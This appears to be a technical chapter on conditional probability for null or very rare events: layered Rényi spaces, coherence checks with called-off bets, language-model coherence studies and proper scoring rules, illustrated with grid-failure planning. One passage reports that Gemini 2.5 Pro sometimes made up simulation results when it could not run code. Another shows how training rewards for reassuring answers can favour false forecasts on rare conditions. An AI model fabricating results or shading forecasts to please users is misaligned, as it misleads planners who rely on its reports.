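Wolfgang Spohn proved the infinite case of the first row in 1986. The finite construction no longer works, because there may be no smallest event with probability 1. For the dart, we can always remove another point from such an event without changing its probability.

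In his proof, Halpern instead compares conditions in pairs. Two conditions B and D are on the same level if both have positive probability given "B or D". If D has probability zero given "B or D", it is on a later level than B. Each level supplies one layer.

The proof has to rule out an endless sequence of conditions, each in an earlier layer than the one before, because the list of layers would then have no beginning. Given that at least one of these conditions is true, each would have probability zero, but by countable additivity their probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.

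Robert Stalnaker's counterexample shows why the theorem needs countable additivity. A number is chosen from 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the only events are finite sets of numbers and sets that leave out finitely many numbers.

1. Given a finite set, every number in it is equally likely. Given an infinite set, every finite set has probability 0 and every infinite set in the model has probability 1. These values form a finitely additive Popper space.
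2. Suppose that the values came from layers. Some layer would be the first to give any finite set a positive probability.
3. The probability of 0, given "0 or n", is 1/2 for every n above 0. That layer would therefore have to give all the numbers the same positive probability.
4. No probability measure can do this, because the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1.

Rényi's ordered measures can represent the example because they may have infinite total size. The first measure gives infinite sets size 1 and finite sets size 0, and the second counts the numbers in a set. Another way to represent the example is to give each number the same infinitesimal probability. A planner could meet the same problem when asking in which year the grid will first fail, if the model has no last year and treats all years alike. Setting a final year avoids the problem.

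Spohn's theorem also requires the permitted conditions to follow Popper's rules, but Halpern proves that layers exist for some narrower classes of conditions too. In one such class, the conditions form trees, as they do for a player who gains information during a game. The top conditions divide all the outcomes into sets that don't overlap, and each condition that branches is divided in the same way. Any countably additive conditional probabilities on a countable class of this kind come from layers, although more than one list of layers may fit. A planner can build such a tree by asking first whether the grid fails, then which of several causes was responsible, and then what happened under each cause. Circular reports like the earlier ones cannot arise, because no two conditions partly overlap.

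Infinitesimals can represent more than the other approaches, but Pruss, in *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, cites arguments that they contain too much information, because there are infinitely many ways to assign infinitesimal probabilities that correspond to no real difference between the events. Halpern notes that lexicographic systems have the advantage of using only standard probability measures. For a finite list of catastrophe scenarios, the layers are enough to calculate the conditional probabilities, and a planner can read them without learning a new kind of number.

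### When two models contain the same information

Models that permit different conditions can have the same layers. Brandenburger and colleagues give the example of two equally likely outcomes, a and b. One model permits the conditions "a", "b" and "a or b", while the other permits only "a or b". Both have a single layer that gives a and b probability 1/2 each.

Some layers may also be unnecessary. Suppose there are four outcomes, and the only permitted conditions are "a or b", "c or d" and "any of the four". Layer 0 gives a and c probability 1/2 each, and layer 1 gives b and d probability 1/2 each. Layer 1 is never used, because layer 0 gives every permitted condition a positive probability. If we calculate the conditional probabilities from these layers and then reconstruct the layers from those probabilities, layer 1 disappears. If we start with conditional probabilities instead, we can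 turn them into layers and recover exactly the same conditional probabilities, provided the permitted conditions are all the non-empty combinations of the members of a finite partition.

Lee continues this work in *Synthese*, defining when two conditional probability systems are equivalent and giving a standard form for equivalent systems. Lee concludes that lexicographic systems and conditional systems of this finite kind encode the same probabilistic information. This helps in comparing AI systems, because two sets of reports can cover different conditions and still reflect the same underlying model.

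The same information can lead to different choices. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) shows that people who use conditional systems behave differently from people who use lexicographic ones. Suppose two generator contracts cost the same and differ only in what happens during a national grid failure. A buyer with lexicographic preferences uses the later layers to break the tie immediately, while a buyer who uses a conditional system can be indifferent today and prefer one contract after learning that the grid has failed.

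### Ranking null scenarios by likelihood

To find out which of two null scenarios is more likely, a planner would naturally suppose that one of them happens and ask which it is. In the seven-scenario model, a storm is then twice as likely as a cyberattack to bring down the grid, and a cyberattack is certain when the alternative is a solar storm. Pruss gives the example of a spinner that can stop at any angle. It has probability zero of stopping exactly at a multiple of 5 degrees, and also at a multiple of 8 degrees. But the circle has 72 multiples of 5 and 45 multiples of 8, so the first event is 1.6 times as likely as the second, given that at least one of them happens.

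This method does not work for all events. Let A be "no national failure", which covers s1 and s2, and let B be "no national failure, or one caused by a storm", which adds s3. Given that A or B happens, both have probability 1, so the method ranks them as equally likely. Their opposites should then be equally likely too. But given a national failure, the opposite of A (a national failure) has probability 1 and the opposite of B (a national failure not caused by a storm) has probability 0.4, so the method ranks the opposite of A higher.

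We could instead ignore the outcomes that two events share and compare only the rest. This can also produce contradictions. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails with probability 1/2 each in layer 0 and lands on its edge in layer 1.

- Heads and tails are equally likely.
- Tails and "heads or edge" have no outcomes in common. Given that the coin lands in any of the three ways, each has probability 1/2, so they are equally likely.
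- Heads and "heads or edge" differ only in the edge, so "heads or edge" is more likely than heads.

Heads and "heads or edge" are both as likely as tails, so they should be equally likely, but the last comparison ranks heads lower. Pruss uses a similar example against one version of this rule.

If the model is finite and every scenario appears in some layer, we can avoid both problems by comparing events in dictionary order. We compare their probabilities in layer 0 and go to the next layer only if there is a tie. Heads and tails each have probability 1/2 in layer 0 and 0 in layer 1, so they are equally likely. "Heads or edge" has probability 1/2 in layer 0 and 1 in layer 1, so it ranks above both. Likewise, B ranks above A in the seven-scenario model because B has a higher probability in layer 1.

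With infinitely many outcomes, conditional probabilities can fail to show which of two events is more likely. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, considers a fair lottery over the points from 0 to 1. One interval runs from 0.1 to 0.2 but leaves out 0.2, and another runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and includes both ends. If the first interval included 0.2, the two would be equally likely. If every possible event is more likely than an impossible one, removing a point must make an interval less likely, so the first interval ranks below the second. But given that the winning point lies in one of the two, each interval has probability 1/2. Measuring length and then counting points doesn't separate them either, because the intervals have the same length and both contain infinitely many points.

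Pruss proves a more general result about rules that turn conditional probabilities into a ranking of all events. The ranking must satisfy the usual axioms and put every possible event above an impossible one. The rule may use only the conditional probabilities and the logical relations between events, so relabelling the outcomes must relabel the ranking in the same way. No such rule works for every system of conditional probabilities on a circle. A fair spinner's conditional probabilities can be the same under every rotation, but a complete ranking of this kind must break that symmetry, and the conditional probabilities provide no basis for choosing how.

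The difficulty remains even if we leave some pairs of events unranked. A second theorem by Pruss shows that if the conditional probabilities respect the spinner's symmetry, no such rule can rank one half of the circle against the other, even as equally likely. A defender of the conditional approach could deny that every pair of events needs a ranking, but these two halves seem as clear a case of equal likelihood as any.

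Thong suggests a weaker rule that avoids these objections. If A has a lower probability than B given "A or B", then A is less likely than B. The rule doesn't apply if the two probabilities are equal. This is enough for most planning. A planner can use a clear difference in an AI system's reports to rank two scenarios, but should not treat equal reports as proof that the scenarios are equally likely.

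### Independence among rare events

Layers can also hide whether rare events are independent. Suppose two undersea cables supply an island with electricity, and each has a 0.001 probability of being cut in a given week. The next table shows three possible relationships between the two cuts.

| P(both cables cut) | P(second cut, given first cut) | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | Independent |
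| 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | A cut to one makes a cut to the other much less likely |
| 0.00003 | 0.03 | A common cause, such as an earthquake, often cuts both |

A layered model puts "neither cable cut" in layer 0, "only the first cut" and "only the second cut" in layer 1, and "both cut" in layer 2. All three rows fit these layers, which give probability zero to a cut in the second cable given a cut in the first. Halpern makes the same point with infinitesimals, using two measures that rank all bets the same way, although the events are independent under only one of them.

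In ordinary probability theory, two events A and B with positive probability are independent if any one of these statements is true, and the other two then follow:

- P(A|B) = P(A).
- P(B|A) = P(B).
- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

These statements may not be equivalent when events have probability zero. The third holds automatically if either event has probability zero, because both sides are 0, but one of the first two can hold while the other fails. In the layered model of the cables, "both cut" has probability 0, and still has probability 0 given that the first cable is cut. A cut in the first cable also has probability 0, but it has probability 1 given that both are cut. A modeller who checks only the first of these conditional probabilities could conclude that the events are independent.

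Checking both directions is still not enough. Halpern gives an example that we can restate using a transformer and the weather. The transformer is working, has fault X or has fault Y, and the weather is calm or stormy.

| Layer | Combination | Probability within the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working, calm | 1 |
| 1 | Fault X, calm | 1/3 |
| 1 | Fault Y, calm | 1/3 |
| 1 | Working, stormy | 1/3 |
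| 2 | Fault X, stormy | 1/3 |
| 2 | Fault Y, stormy | 2/3 |

Learning the weather leaves the probability of "working" at 1 and of each fault at 0. Learning the transformer's state leaves the probability of a storm at 0. By this test, the transformer and the weather are independent. But given that the transformer has a fault, the probability of fault X is 1/2, and it falls to 1/3 if the weather is also stormy. So the weather does affect which fault occurs, but we can see this only by supposing that there is a fault.

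A better test therefore repeats the comparison within every narrower set of possibilities, including the null ones. *A Note on Stochastic Independence without Savage-Null Events* (Battigalli and Veronesi, 1996) gives two sets of axioms for an independence property that the economist Peter Hammond had proposed for conditional probability systems. Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny give a stricter definition. It requires the conditional probabilities to be a limit of ordinary models in which the quantities are independent and every permitted condition has a positive probability. Halpern reports that quantities that satisfy this definition always pass the repeated test, but that some pass the test without satisfying the definition.

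Following the stricter definition, a modeller can build independence into a layered model by starting with small ordinary probabilities, multiplying them for the events that should be independent, and only then shrinking them to find the layers. The finished layers would still be the same for all three versions of the cable example. If a planner needs to know whether one failure makes another more likely, the modeller should keep the ordinary probabilities and ask the AI system directly how likely the second cable is to be cut if the first one is.

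## Checking a set of reports for coherence

A modeller who calculates every conditional probability from the same layers will always satisfy the product rule, but an AI system that answers one question at a time may break it because it can calculate each answer afresh. The planner needs to know whether a single Rényi space could produce all the answers. De Finetti's betting test can settle this, but it must be modified when a condition has probability zero.

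### Sure loss and called-off bets

De Finetti's test treats each reported probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 unit, which a bettor may either buy or sell. The reports fail if the bettor can combine such bets into a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the system loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple case in which a system assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. The bettor sells the system both bets for a total of 1.1 units and pays back 1 whichever outcome occurs. De Finetti proved that a finite set of unconditional reports passes this test exactly when some probability measure agrees with all of them.

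A conditional report needs a different kind of bet. A called-off bet on A given C goes ahead only if C happens, and otherwise the buyer gets the price back. If the price is q and the bet pays 1 unit, the buyer's gain is:

- 1 − q if A and C both happen
- −q if C happens without A
- 0 if C does not happen.

Called-off bets enforce the product rule. Suppose a system reports a probability of 0.02 that the grid fails, 0.3 that the hospitals keep their power given a failure, and 0.01 that both happen. The last number should be 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. A bettor can exploit the error with three bets:

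1. Sell a bet on "the grid fails and the hospitals keep their power" for 0.01.
2. Buy a called-off bet on the hospitals keeping their power, given a failure, for 0.3.
3. Buy a bet that pays 0.3 units if the grid fails, for 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006.

If the grid doesn't fail, the bettor gains 0.01 on the first bet, gets a refund on the second and loses 0.006 on the third, for a profit of 0.004. If the grid fails and the hospitals keep their power, the results are −0.99, 0.7 and 0.294, which also add up to 0.004. If the grid fails and the hospitals lose power, the results are 0.01, −0.3 and 0.294, with the same total. In every case, the profit is the difference between 0.01 and 0.006. If the reported number were too low instead of too high, the bettor would reverse all three bets.

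### Why a null condition escapes the test

Suppose the system reports that, given a grid failure, the hospitals keep their power with probability 0.7 and lose it with probability 0.7. These reports contradict each other. A bettor can sell both called-off bets for a total of 1.4 units and pay out 1 if the grid fails, gaining 0.4. But if the grid doesn't fail, both bets are called off and the bettor gains nothing.

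To profit in either case, the bettor also sells a bet that pays 0.4 if the grid fails. That payout cancels the 0.4 gain, so either way the bettor keeps the price of the extra bet, 0.4 × P(failure).

| Reported probability of a grid failure | Sure profit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000004 |
| 0 | 0 |

When the reported probability of the condition is zero, the reports still contradict each other, but the contradiction no longer guarantees a profit. Called-off bets therefore add no constraint, just as the product rule adds none because it reduces to 0 = 0.

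The remedy is to ignore the outcomes in which every bet is called off and check whether the bettor profits in all the others. Here the remaining outcomes are "the grid fails and the hospitals keep their power" and "the grid fails and the hospitals lose their power". The bettor gains 0.4 in both, so the reports are incoherent. A finite set of reports is coherent exactly when no combination of bets, including bets that are called off if their condition fails, gives the bettor a profit in every outcome where at least one bet stands.

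The table also points to a problem with conditions that are rare but have positive probability. Measuring incoherence by the size of the sure profit will find almost none in reports conditional on a one-in-a-million event, however badly they contradict each other. These reports also need to be checked against each other on the assumption that the condition holds.

### The layered procedure

There are infinitely many combinations of bets, so nobody can try them one by one. Coletti and Scozzafava (1998), in *Null Events and Stochastical Independence*, use an algorithm that solves a series of linear systems instead. For a finite set of reports, it works like this:

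1. List the outcomes that lie inside at least one condition, divided as finely as the reports require. An unconditional report counts as having a condition that covers every outcome. Give each outcome an unknown probability of zero or more, and require these to add up to 1.
2. For each report P(A|C) = q, write the equation P(A and C) = q × P(C) in terms of the unknowns. If the equations have no solution, the reports are incoherent.
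3. Collect the conditions that have probability zero in every solution. If there are none, the reports are coherent.
4. Keep only the reports with those conditions, and return to step 1.

Each round assigns a positive probability to at least one condition, so the procedure always ends. If it succeeds, the solutions from successive rounds are layers that produce all the reports.

Coletti and Scozzafava illustrate the procedure with a coin that could come to rest standing, for instance by leaning against a wall. If it does, someone tosses it again. The four outcomes are heads at once, tails at once, standing and then heads, and standing and then tails, with probabilities x1, x2, x3 and x4. Someone reports probability 1/2 for each of the first two outcomes. Given that the coin stands, they also report 1/2 each for heads and tails on the second toss.

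In the first round, the equations are x1 = 1/2, x2 = 1/2, x3 = (x3 + x4)/2 and x4 = (x3 + x4)/2. The four probabilities add up to 1, so x3 and x4 must be zero, and the last two equations become 0 = 0. The condition "the coin stands" therefore has probability zero and goes to the second round, where only the last two outcomes remain. Their new probabilities must be equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/2, and the reports are coherent. If the procedure required every condition to have a positive probability, as the ratio formula does, it would wrongly reject these reports.

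Suppose instead that both reports about the second toss are 0.7. The first round still has a solution, because 0 = 0.7 × 0. In the second round, the two probabilities would have to be 0.7 each and also add up to 1, which is impossible.

Some sets of reports need more rounds. In another of Coletti and Scozzafava's cases, events A and B both have probability zero, and A also has probability zero given B. The first round gives all the probability to outcomes where neither event occurs, the second to outcomes where B occurs but A does not, and the third to outcomes where A occurs.

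Real reports need some tolerance for rounding. If a system gives three equally likely causes a probability of 0.33 each, the total is 0.99 and an exact test fails. The planner can allow each report to be off by 0.005, which turns the equation into two inequalities:

(q − 0.005) × P(C) ≤ P(A and C) ≤ (q + 0.005) × P(C).

These are still linear, so standard software can solve them.

The same software can show what a set of reports implies about a question nobody has asked. The planner tries different values for the missing answer and finds the range that keeps the whole set coherent.

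### Four reports that fail only together

The storm, cyberattack and equipment-fault reports showed that circular odds can satisfy Rényi's axioms on a short list of conditions. Halpern has an example with four states, w1 to w4, and these reports:

- P(w1|w1 or w3) = 1/3
- P(w4|w2 or w4) = 1/3
- P(w1|w1 or w2) = 1/2
- P(w4|w3 or w4) = 1/2.

The states could be four possible causes of a grid failure, with a planner asking about two at a time. Each condition is then a pair of causes, and no pair contains another, so the reports pass every product-rule check that applies to them.

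Coherence also requires "any of the four states" to be a permitted condition. Let x1, x2, x3 and x4 be the probabilities of the states given that condition. The product rule now applies to every report:

1. The first report gives x1 = (x1 + x3)/3, so x3 = 2 × x1.
2. The second gives x4 = (x2 + x4)/3, so x2 = 2 × x4.
3. The third gives x1 = x2.
4. The fourth gives x4 = x3.
5. Combining these, x1 = x2 = 2 × x4 = 2 × x3 = 4 × x1. This is possible only if x1 is zero, and then the other three are zero as well.
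6. But the four probabilities must add up to 1, which is a contradiction.

No Rényi space that permits the set of all four states as a condition can produce these reports. Adding layers doesn't help, because the layered procedure already fails in its first round.

A bettor can profit from the contradiction by buying the called-off bets in the first two reports for 1/3 each and selling those in the last two for 1/2 each. In each state, one purchase and one sale go ahead.

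| True state | Gain on the bet bought | Gain on the bet sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/6 |
| w2 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| w3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| w4 | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/6 |

Any three of the four reports are coherent together. For example, if the probabilities of w1, w2, w3 and w4 are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 4 : 1, the first three reports are correct and only the fourth is wrong. Someone who checked every pair and every group of three would therefore find nothing wrong. With a longer circle of states, checks on even larger groups can miss the contradiction.

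*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) makes a similar point about bettors who may combine bets on only a few statements at a time. Allowing larger combinations never reduces the largest sure profit and can increase it, so a system that is safe from small combinations may still be vulnerable to larger ones. Dragonevskiy also notes that a complete check is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of statements. The difficulty is the number of outcomes, since thirty logically unrelated statements can be true or false in more than a billion combinations. This is rarely a problem for a planner with a list of scenarios. The seven-scenario model of blackouts needs only seven unknowns, or fourteen if we also distinguish whether the hospitals keep their power.

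### How coherent language models are

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probability judgments were often incoherent, with systematic errors like those people make. Later studies measured the errors in newer models and looked for their causes.

In one of the most thorough tests, Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each day. They gave a model a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The ranges came from four bins with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, which can be combined into 14 events. They asked about each event in a separate chat, as if the questions came from different users. They measured incoherence by the largest sure profit per unit staked, which equals the smallest amount by which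 reports must be allowed to move for the whole set to become coherent.

In one example, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by about 0.033. A bettor who bets a third of a unit on each report makes a sure profit of about 0.011. Raising the first two reports by about 0.011 each and lowering the third by the same amount would make them consistent.

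The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The fifteen models also included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier versions of today's strongest systems. Models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less than coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B:

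- Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the incoherence.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.
- Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each bin made it more coherent, but giving it a step-by-step forecasting procedure or a news headline made it less so.
- Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" also made it less coherent.
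- Questions about two stocks together, or about several days, produced more incoherence than questions about one stock on one day.

Filbry and colleagues confirmed that models answer more coherently when asked related questions together. They asked three models real forecasting questions, such as whether a film would get a rating of 95% or more, and tested whether the answers obeyed basic rules of probability. When the related questions were in separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in one of 30 cases.

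Asking questions together is therefore a good way to get a usable set of numbers. But when earlier answers are in the same chat, the AI can adjust later ones to fit, even if the first was a poor guess. Separate chats are better for testing whether its answers are stable. A planner can do both, using the separate answers as a test and the joint answers in the planning model.

Measured coherence also depends on how the probabilities are extracted. Li and colleagues asked models about 480 pairs of opposite statements, such as "the label is X" and "the label is not X", whose probabilities should add up to 1. The sums from Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce. Qwen3.8-27B's sums were off by an average of 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers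 read them from its next-token probabilities. The model rejected both statements in 196 of the 480 pairs when next-token probabilities were used.

Combining answers from different models is riskier still. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), several language models each supply the probability of one outcome from a complete list. The three probabilities for the party that would win the 2026 election for governor of New York added up to about 1.34 rather than 1, and those for emergency declarations by the World Health Organization in 2026 added up to 0.71. Each model may have been coherent on its own, so a planner who takes the probability of a storm from one model and that of a cyberattack from another should check the total.

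### Why the same model gives different answers

Dragonevskiy offers one explanation for inconsistency between chats. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from optimists, who say the hospitals would keep their power, and half from pessimists, who say they would not. Optimists write 60% of the technical prose, and pessimists write 60% of the casual prose. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "the hospitals keep their power" probability 0.6 after a technical question and 0.4 after a casual one. A bettor can buy a bet on that claim at 0.4, sell it at 0.6 and make 0.2 whatever happens. More training text of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency, because the model already predicts such text perfectly.

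One could object that the model is behaving correctly, because the style of a text is evidence about who wrote it. Dragonevskiy replies that users choose their own wording, so it gives no information about the hospitals. The reply is convincing, but the theorem covers only models trained purely to predict text. Developers usually train their models further, which can teach the models to ignore the wording.

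Dragonevskiy tried such training on small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before this training, the models' answers within any one question format were nearly coherent, but a bettor could make a sure profit of up to 0.15 per unit by exploiting negations and changes of format. Training against a simulated bettor cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold. In half of the runs, however, the model did this by giving uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented that.

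### Whether models update as Bayes' theorem requires

Bayes' theorem follows from the product rule. It implies that the odds between two hypotheses after new evidence should equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If a storm is twice as likely as a cyberattack, and an alarm is five times as likely after a cyberattack as after a storm, the alarm should change the odds from 2 to 1 for the storm to 5 to 2 for the cyberattack.

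In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models, which are trained only to predict text, update their probabilities as the theorem requires. In one example, the two hypotheses were that the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare and that it is Jane Austen, and the evidence was that the speaker prefers "social observers". The researchers used the model's output probabilities to find the odds between the hypotheses before and after the evidence, and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. They then compared the actual change in the odds with the change Bayes' theorem requires.

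Across 6,460 cases, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and larger models generally did better. But all the models changed their odds too little, a consistent error of scale that correlation does not measure. For the Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by only about 3.

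Two later studies compared models' conclusions with the models' earlier answers. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, did this for sets of four hypotheses. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models made judgments about men and women. The models' final probabilities were consistently lower than those implied by their own starting probabilities and assessments of the evidence.

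Models can do much better when they reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and asked models to identify a protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt contained every probability needed for the calculation. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was on average more than 30 percentage points below the exact Bayesian value. With reasoning, recent models were almost exact, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

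In a harder version, the answer required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up the simulation's results. When it could run Python, it came close to the correct answer. A planner should therefore let the AI system use code for calculations, including the layered procedure. Using code protects against bad arithmetic but not against bad inputs, which this test didn't cover because the researchers had supplied all the probabilities.

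### "Suppose" and "if"

The wording of a conditional question can also change what the answer measures. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models on 144 conditional statements about everyday situations. For example, they asked for the probability of "His TV will be working" after "Suppose Mark is wearing socks". They also asked for the probability or acceptability of the whole sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working."

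The ratings didn't match because most of the models judged the whole sentence by whether its first part was relevant to its second, as well as by the conditional probability. Allowing for conditional probability, Qwen 2.5 72B rated sentences in which the first part supported the second 0.30 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than sentences in which it was irrelevant. People show a similar effect more consistently. For example, Mark's television probably does work when he is wearing socks, but a sentence saying so sounds odd because the socks have nothing to do with whether the television works.

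A planner who wants P(A|C) should therefore write "Suppose the whole grid fails. How likely are the hospitals to keep their power for a week?" rather than ask how plausible it is that "if the grid fails, the hospitals will keep their power". That sentence could get a low rating merely because a grid failure is no reason for the hospitals to keep their power.

Conditional answers can also conflict with unconditional ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked models' direct conditional estimates against four inequalities they should satisfy. No model satisfied all four in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area. This figure makes the models look less coherent than they are, because the test allowed an error of only one part in 100 million.

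### Do these results apply to rare conditions?

None of these experiments appears to have deliberately used a condition with probability zero, or one as rare as a national grid failure. Andrews and Sarkar's events were ordinary movements in share prices, and Orth and colleagues' conditions were things like sunbathing on a beach. Filbry and colleagues raised any probability below one in a million to that value in their tests of updating, to avoid dividing by zero. A model that had wrongly ruled out a hypothesis therefore got the same score as one that had given it a one-in-a-million chance.

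The usual measures are also insensitive to rare events. Suppose a model gives a grid failure probability 0.0001 in one chat and 0.01 in another. The answers differ by a factor of 100, but the guaranteed profit from betting against them is only about 0.005 per unit staked. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) uses a measure that is more sensitive near 0 and 1, based on a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. A set of forecasts fails if the guaranteed profit in this market is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the profit from giving the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election. The two grid reports would produce a profit of about 0.008 and pass.

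One of Andrews and Sarkar's additional experiments is a better model. They asked GPT-OSS-120B for probabilities of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and told it to suppose in every case that the company's shares were still trading. The average sure profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the average for next-day returns. Survival is not a rare condition, but every question shared it, so the experiment tested whether the probabilities given survival were coherent with each other, and the result doesn't depend on how likely survival is.

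The same design would work for a grid failure. In separate chats, the planner asks the system to suppose that the whole national grid fails and to estimate the probability of each possible cause. The planner also asks how likely the hospitals are to keep their power under each cause and overall. The planner can then use the layered procedure to check all the answers together, even if the system gives the failure itself probability zero.

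### Different answers can all pass

Suppose two systems answer these questions, with a storm, a cyberattack and an equipment fault as the only possible causes.

| Report | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| A national failure happens | 0 | 0 |
| Cause, given a failure: storm, cyberattack, fault | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Hospitals keep their power, given each cause | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 |
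| Hospitals keep their power, given a failure | 0.35 | 0.94 |

Both sets are coherent. System X's answers match those from layer 1 of the seven-scenario model, and for System Y, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.94. System X's answers suggest that the hospitals urgently need better backup power, while System Y's suggest that they have almost enough. No bet can show which is right. The planner needs evidence about the hospitals, such as what happened to them in smaller failures.

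A coherent system can be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Dragonevskiy found a milder case in a trained model with 7 billion parameters. Its answers were almost perfectly coherent, but some of that coherence came from overconfidence, because the model was almost completely certain on most questions.

Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem to show that moving a set of incoherent reports to the nearest coherent set reduces its total squared error, whatever happens. If a system gives the hospitals a probability of 0.7 of keeping their power and 0.7 of losing it, the nearest coherent reports are 0.5 and 0.5. If the grid fails, the total squared error will be 0.50 instead of 0.58. But the 0.5 comes from arithmetic, not from evidence about the hospitals.

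## Getting honest answers about conditions that may never occur

System X and System Y gave coherent but very different answers about the hospitals, so a planner needs a reason beyond coherence to trust either of them. The usual way to encourage good forecasts is to score them against what happens. For a conditional forecast, this works only if the condition has a reasonable chance of occurring.

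### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty or a reward. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that someone who always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25.

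A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect no lower penalty than the one they get by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a forecaster believes p and reports q:

1. With probability p the event happens, and the penalty is (1 − q)².
2. With probability 1 − p it doesn't happen, and the penalty is q².
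3. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the second term, (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.3 and 0.57 for reporting 0.9, so the false report raises the expected penalty by 0.36.

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. For example, using the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.3 but only 0.3 for reporting 0.

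A score can influence an AI system only if somebody uses it to train the system or to choose between systems. Some developers already train with scores. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting model whose main training reward is the negative of its Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares copies of GPT-OSS-120B that were trained on questions from the news and differed only in which of five strictly proper scoring rules was used. Training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training with the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gave the lowest calibration error. A proper rule therefore makes the honest report the best one, but it does not guarantee that training will find it.

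### The vanishing incentive

Now suppose we score a forecast of A given C only if C happens, just as a called-off bet stands only if C happens. The forecaster pays for a false report with probability P(C), so its expected cost is

P(C) × (q − p)².

The next table gives this cost for a forecaster who believes that the hospitals would keep their power with probability 0.3 but reports 0.9.

| P(C) | Expected cost of the false report |
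|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000036 |
| 0 | 0 |

When condition C has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, an honest report still has the lowest expected penalty, but almost any other incentive can outweigh that advantage. If training also gives a system 0.001 units for an answer that users find reassuring, that bonus is nearly 2,800 times the expected penalty for the false report. When P(C) is zero, all reports have the same expected penalty.

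We could divide the penalty by P(C), which brings the expected cost back to 0.36 for a one-in-a-million condition. But the forecaster then pays nothing in almost every case and up to 810,000 units if the grid fails and the hospitals lose power. Few people could pay such a penalty, and a developer would need about a million trials to see the condition once. If P(C) is zero, we can't divide by it, and multiplying the penalty by any finite number leaves its expected value at zero.

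Changing the scoring rule doesn't help either. With the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the false report is P(C) × 1.03, which shrinks just as fast. Scoring P(A and C) as an ordinary forecast, whether or not the grid fails, makes the penalty even smaller. The false report changes that forecast from 0.0000003 to 0.0000009, and the squared difference is a millionth of the penalty in the table.

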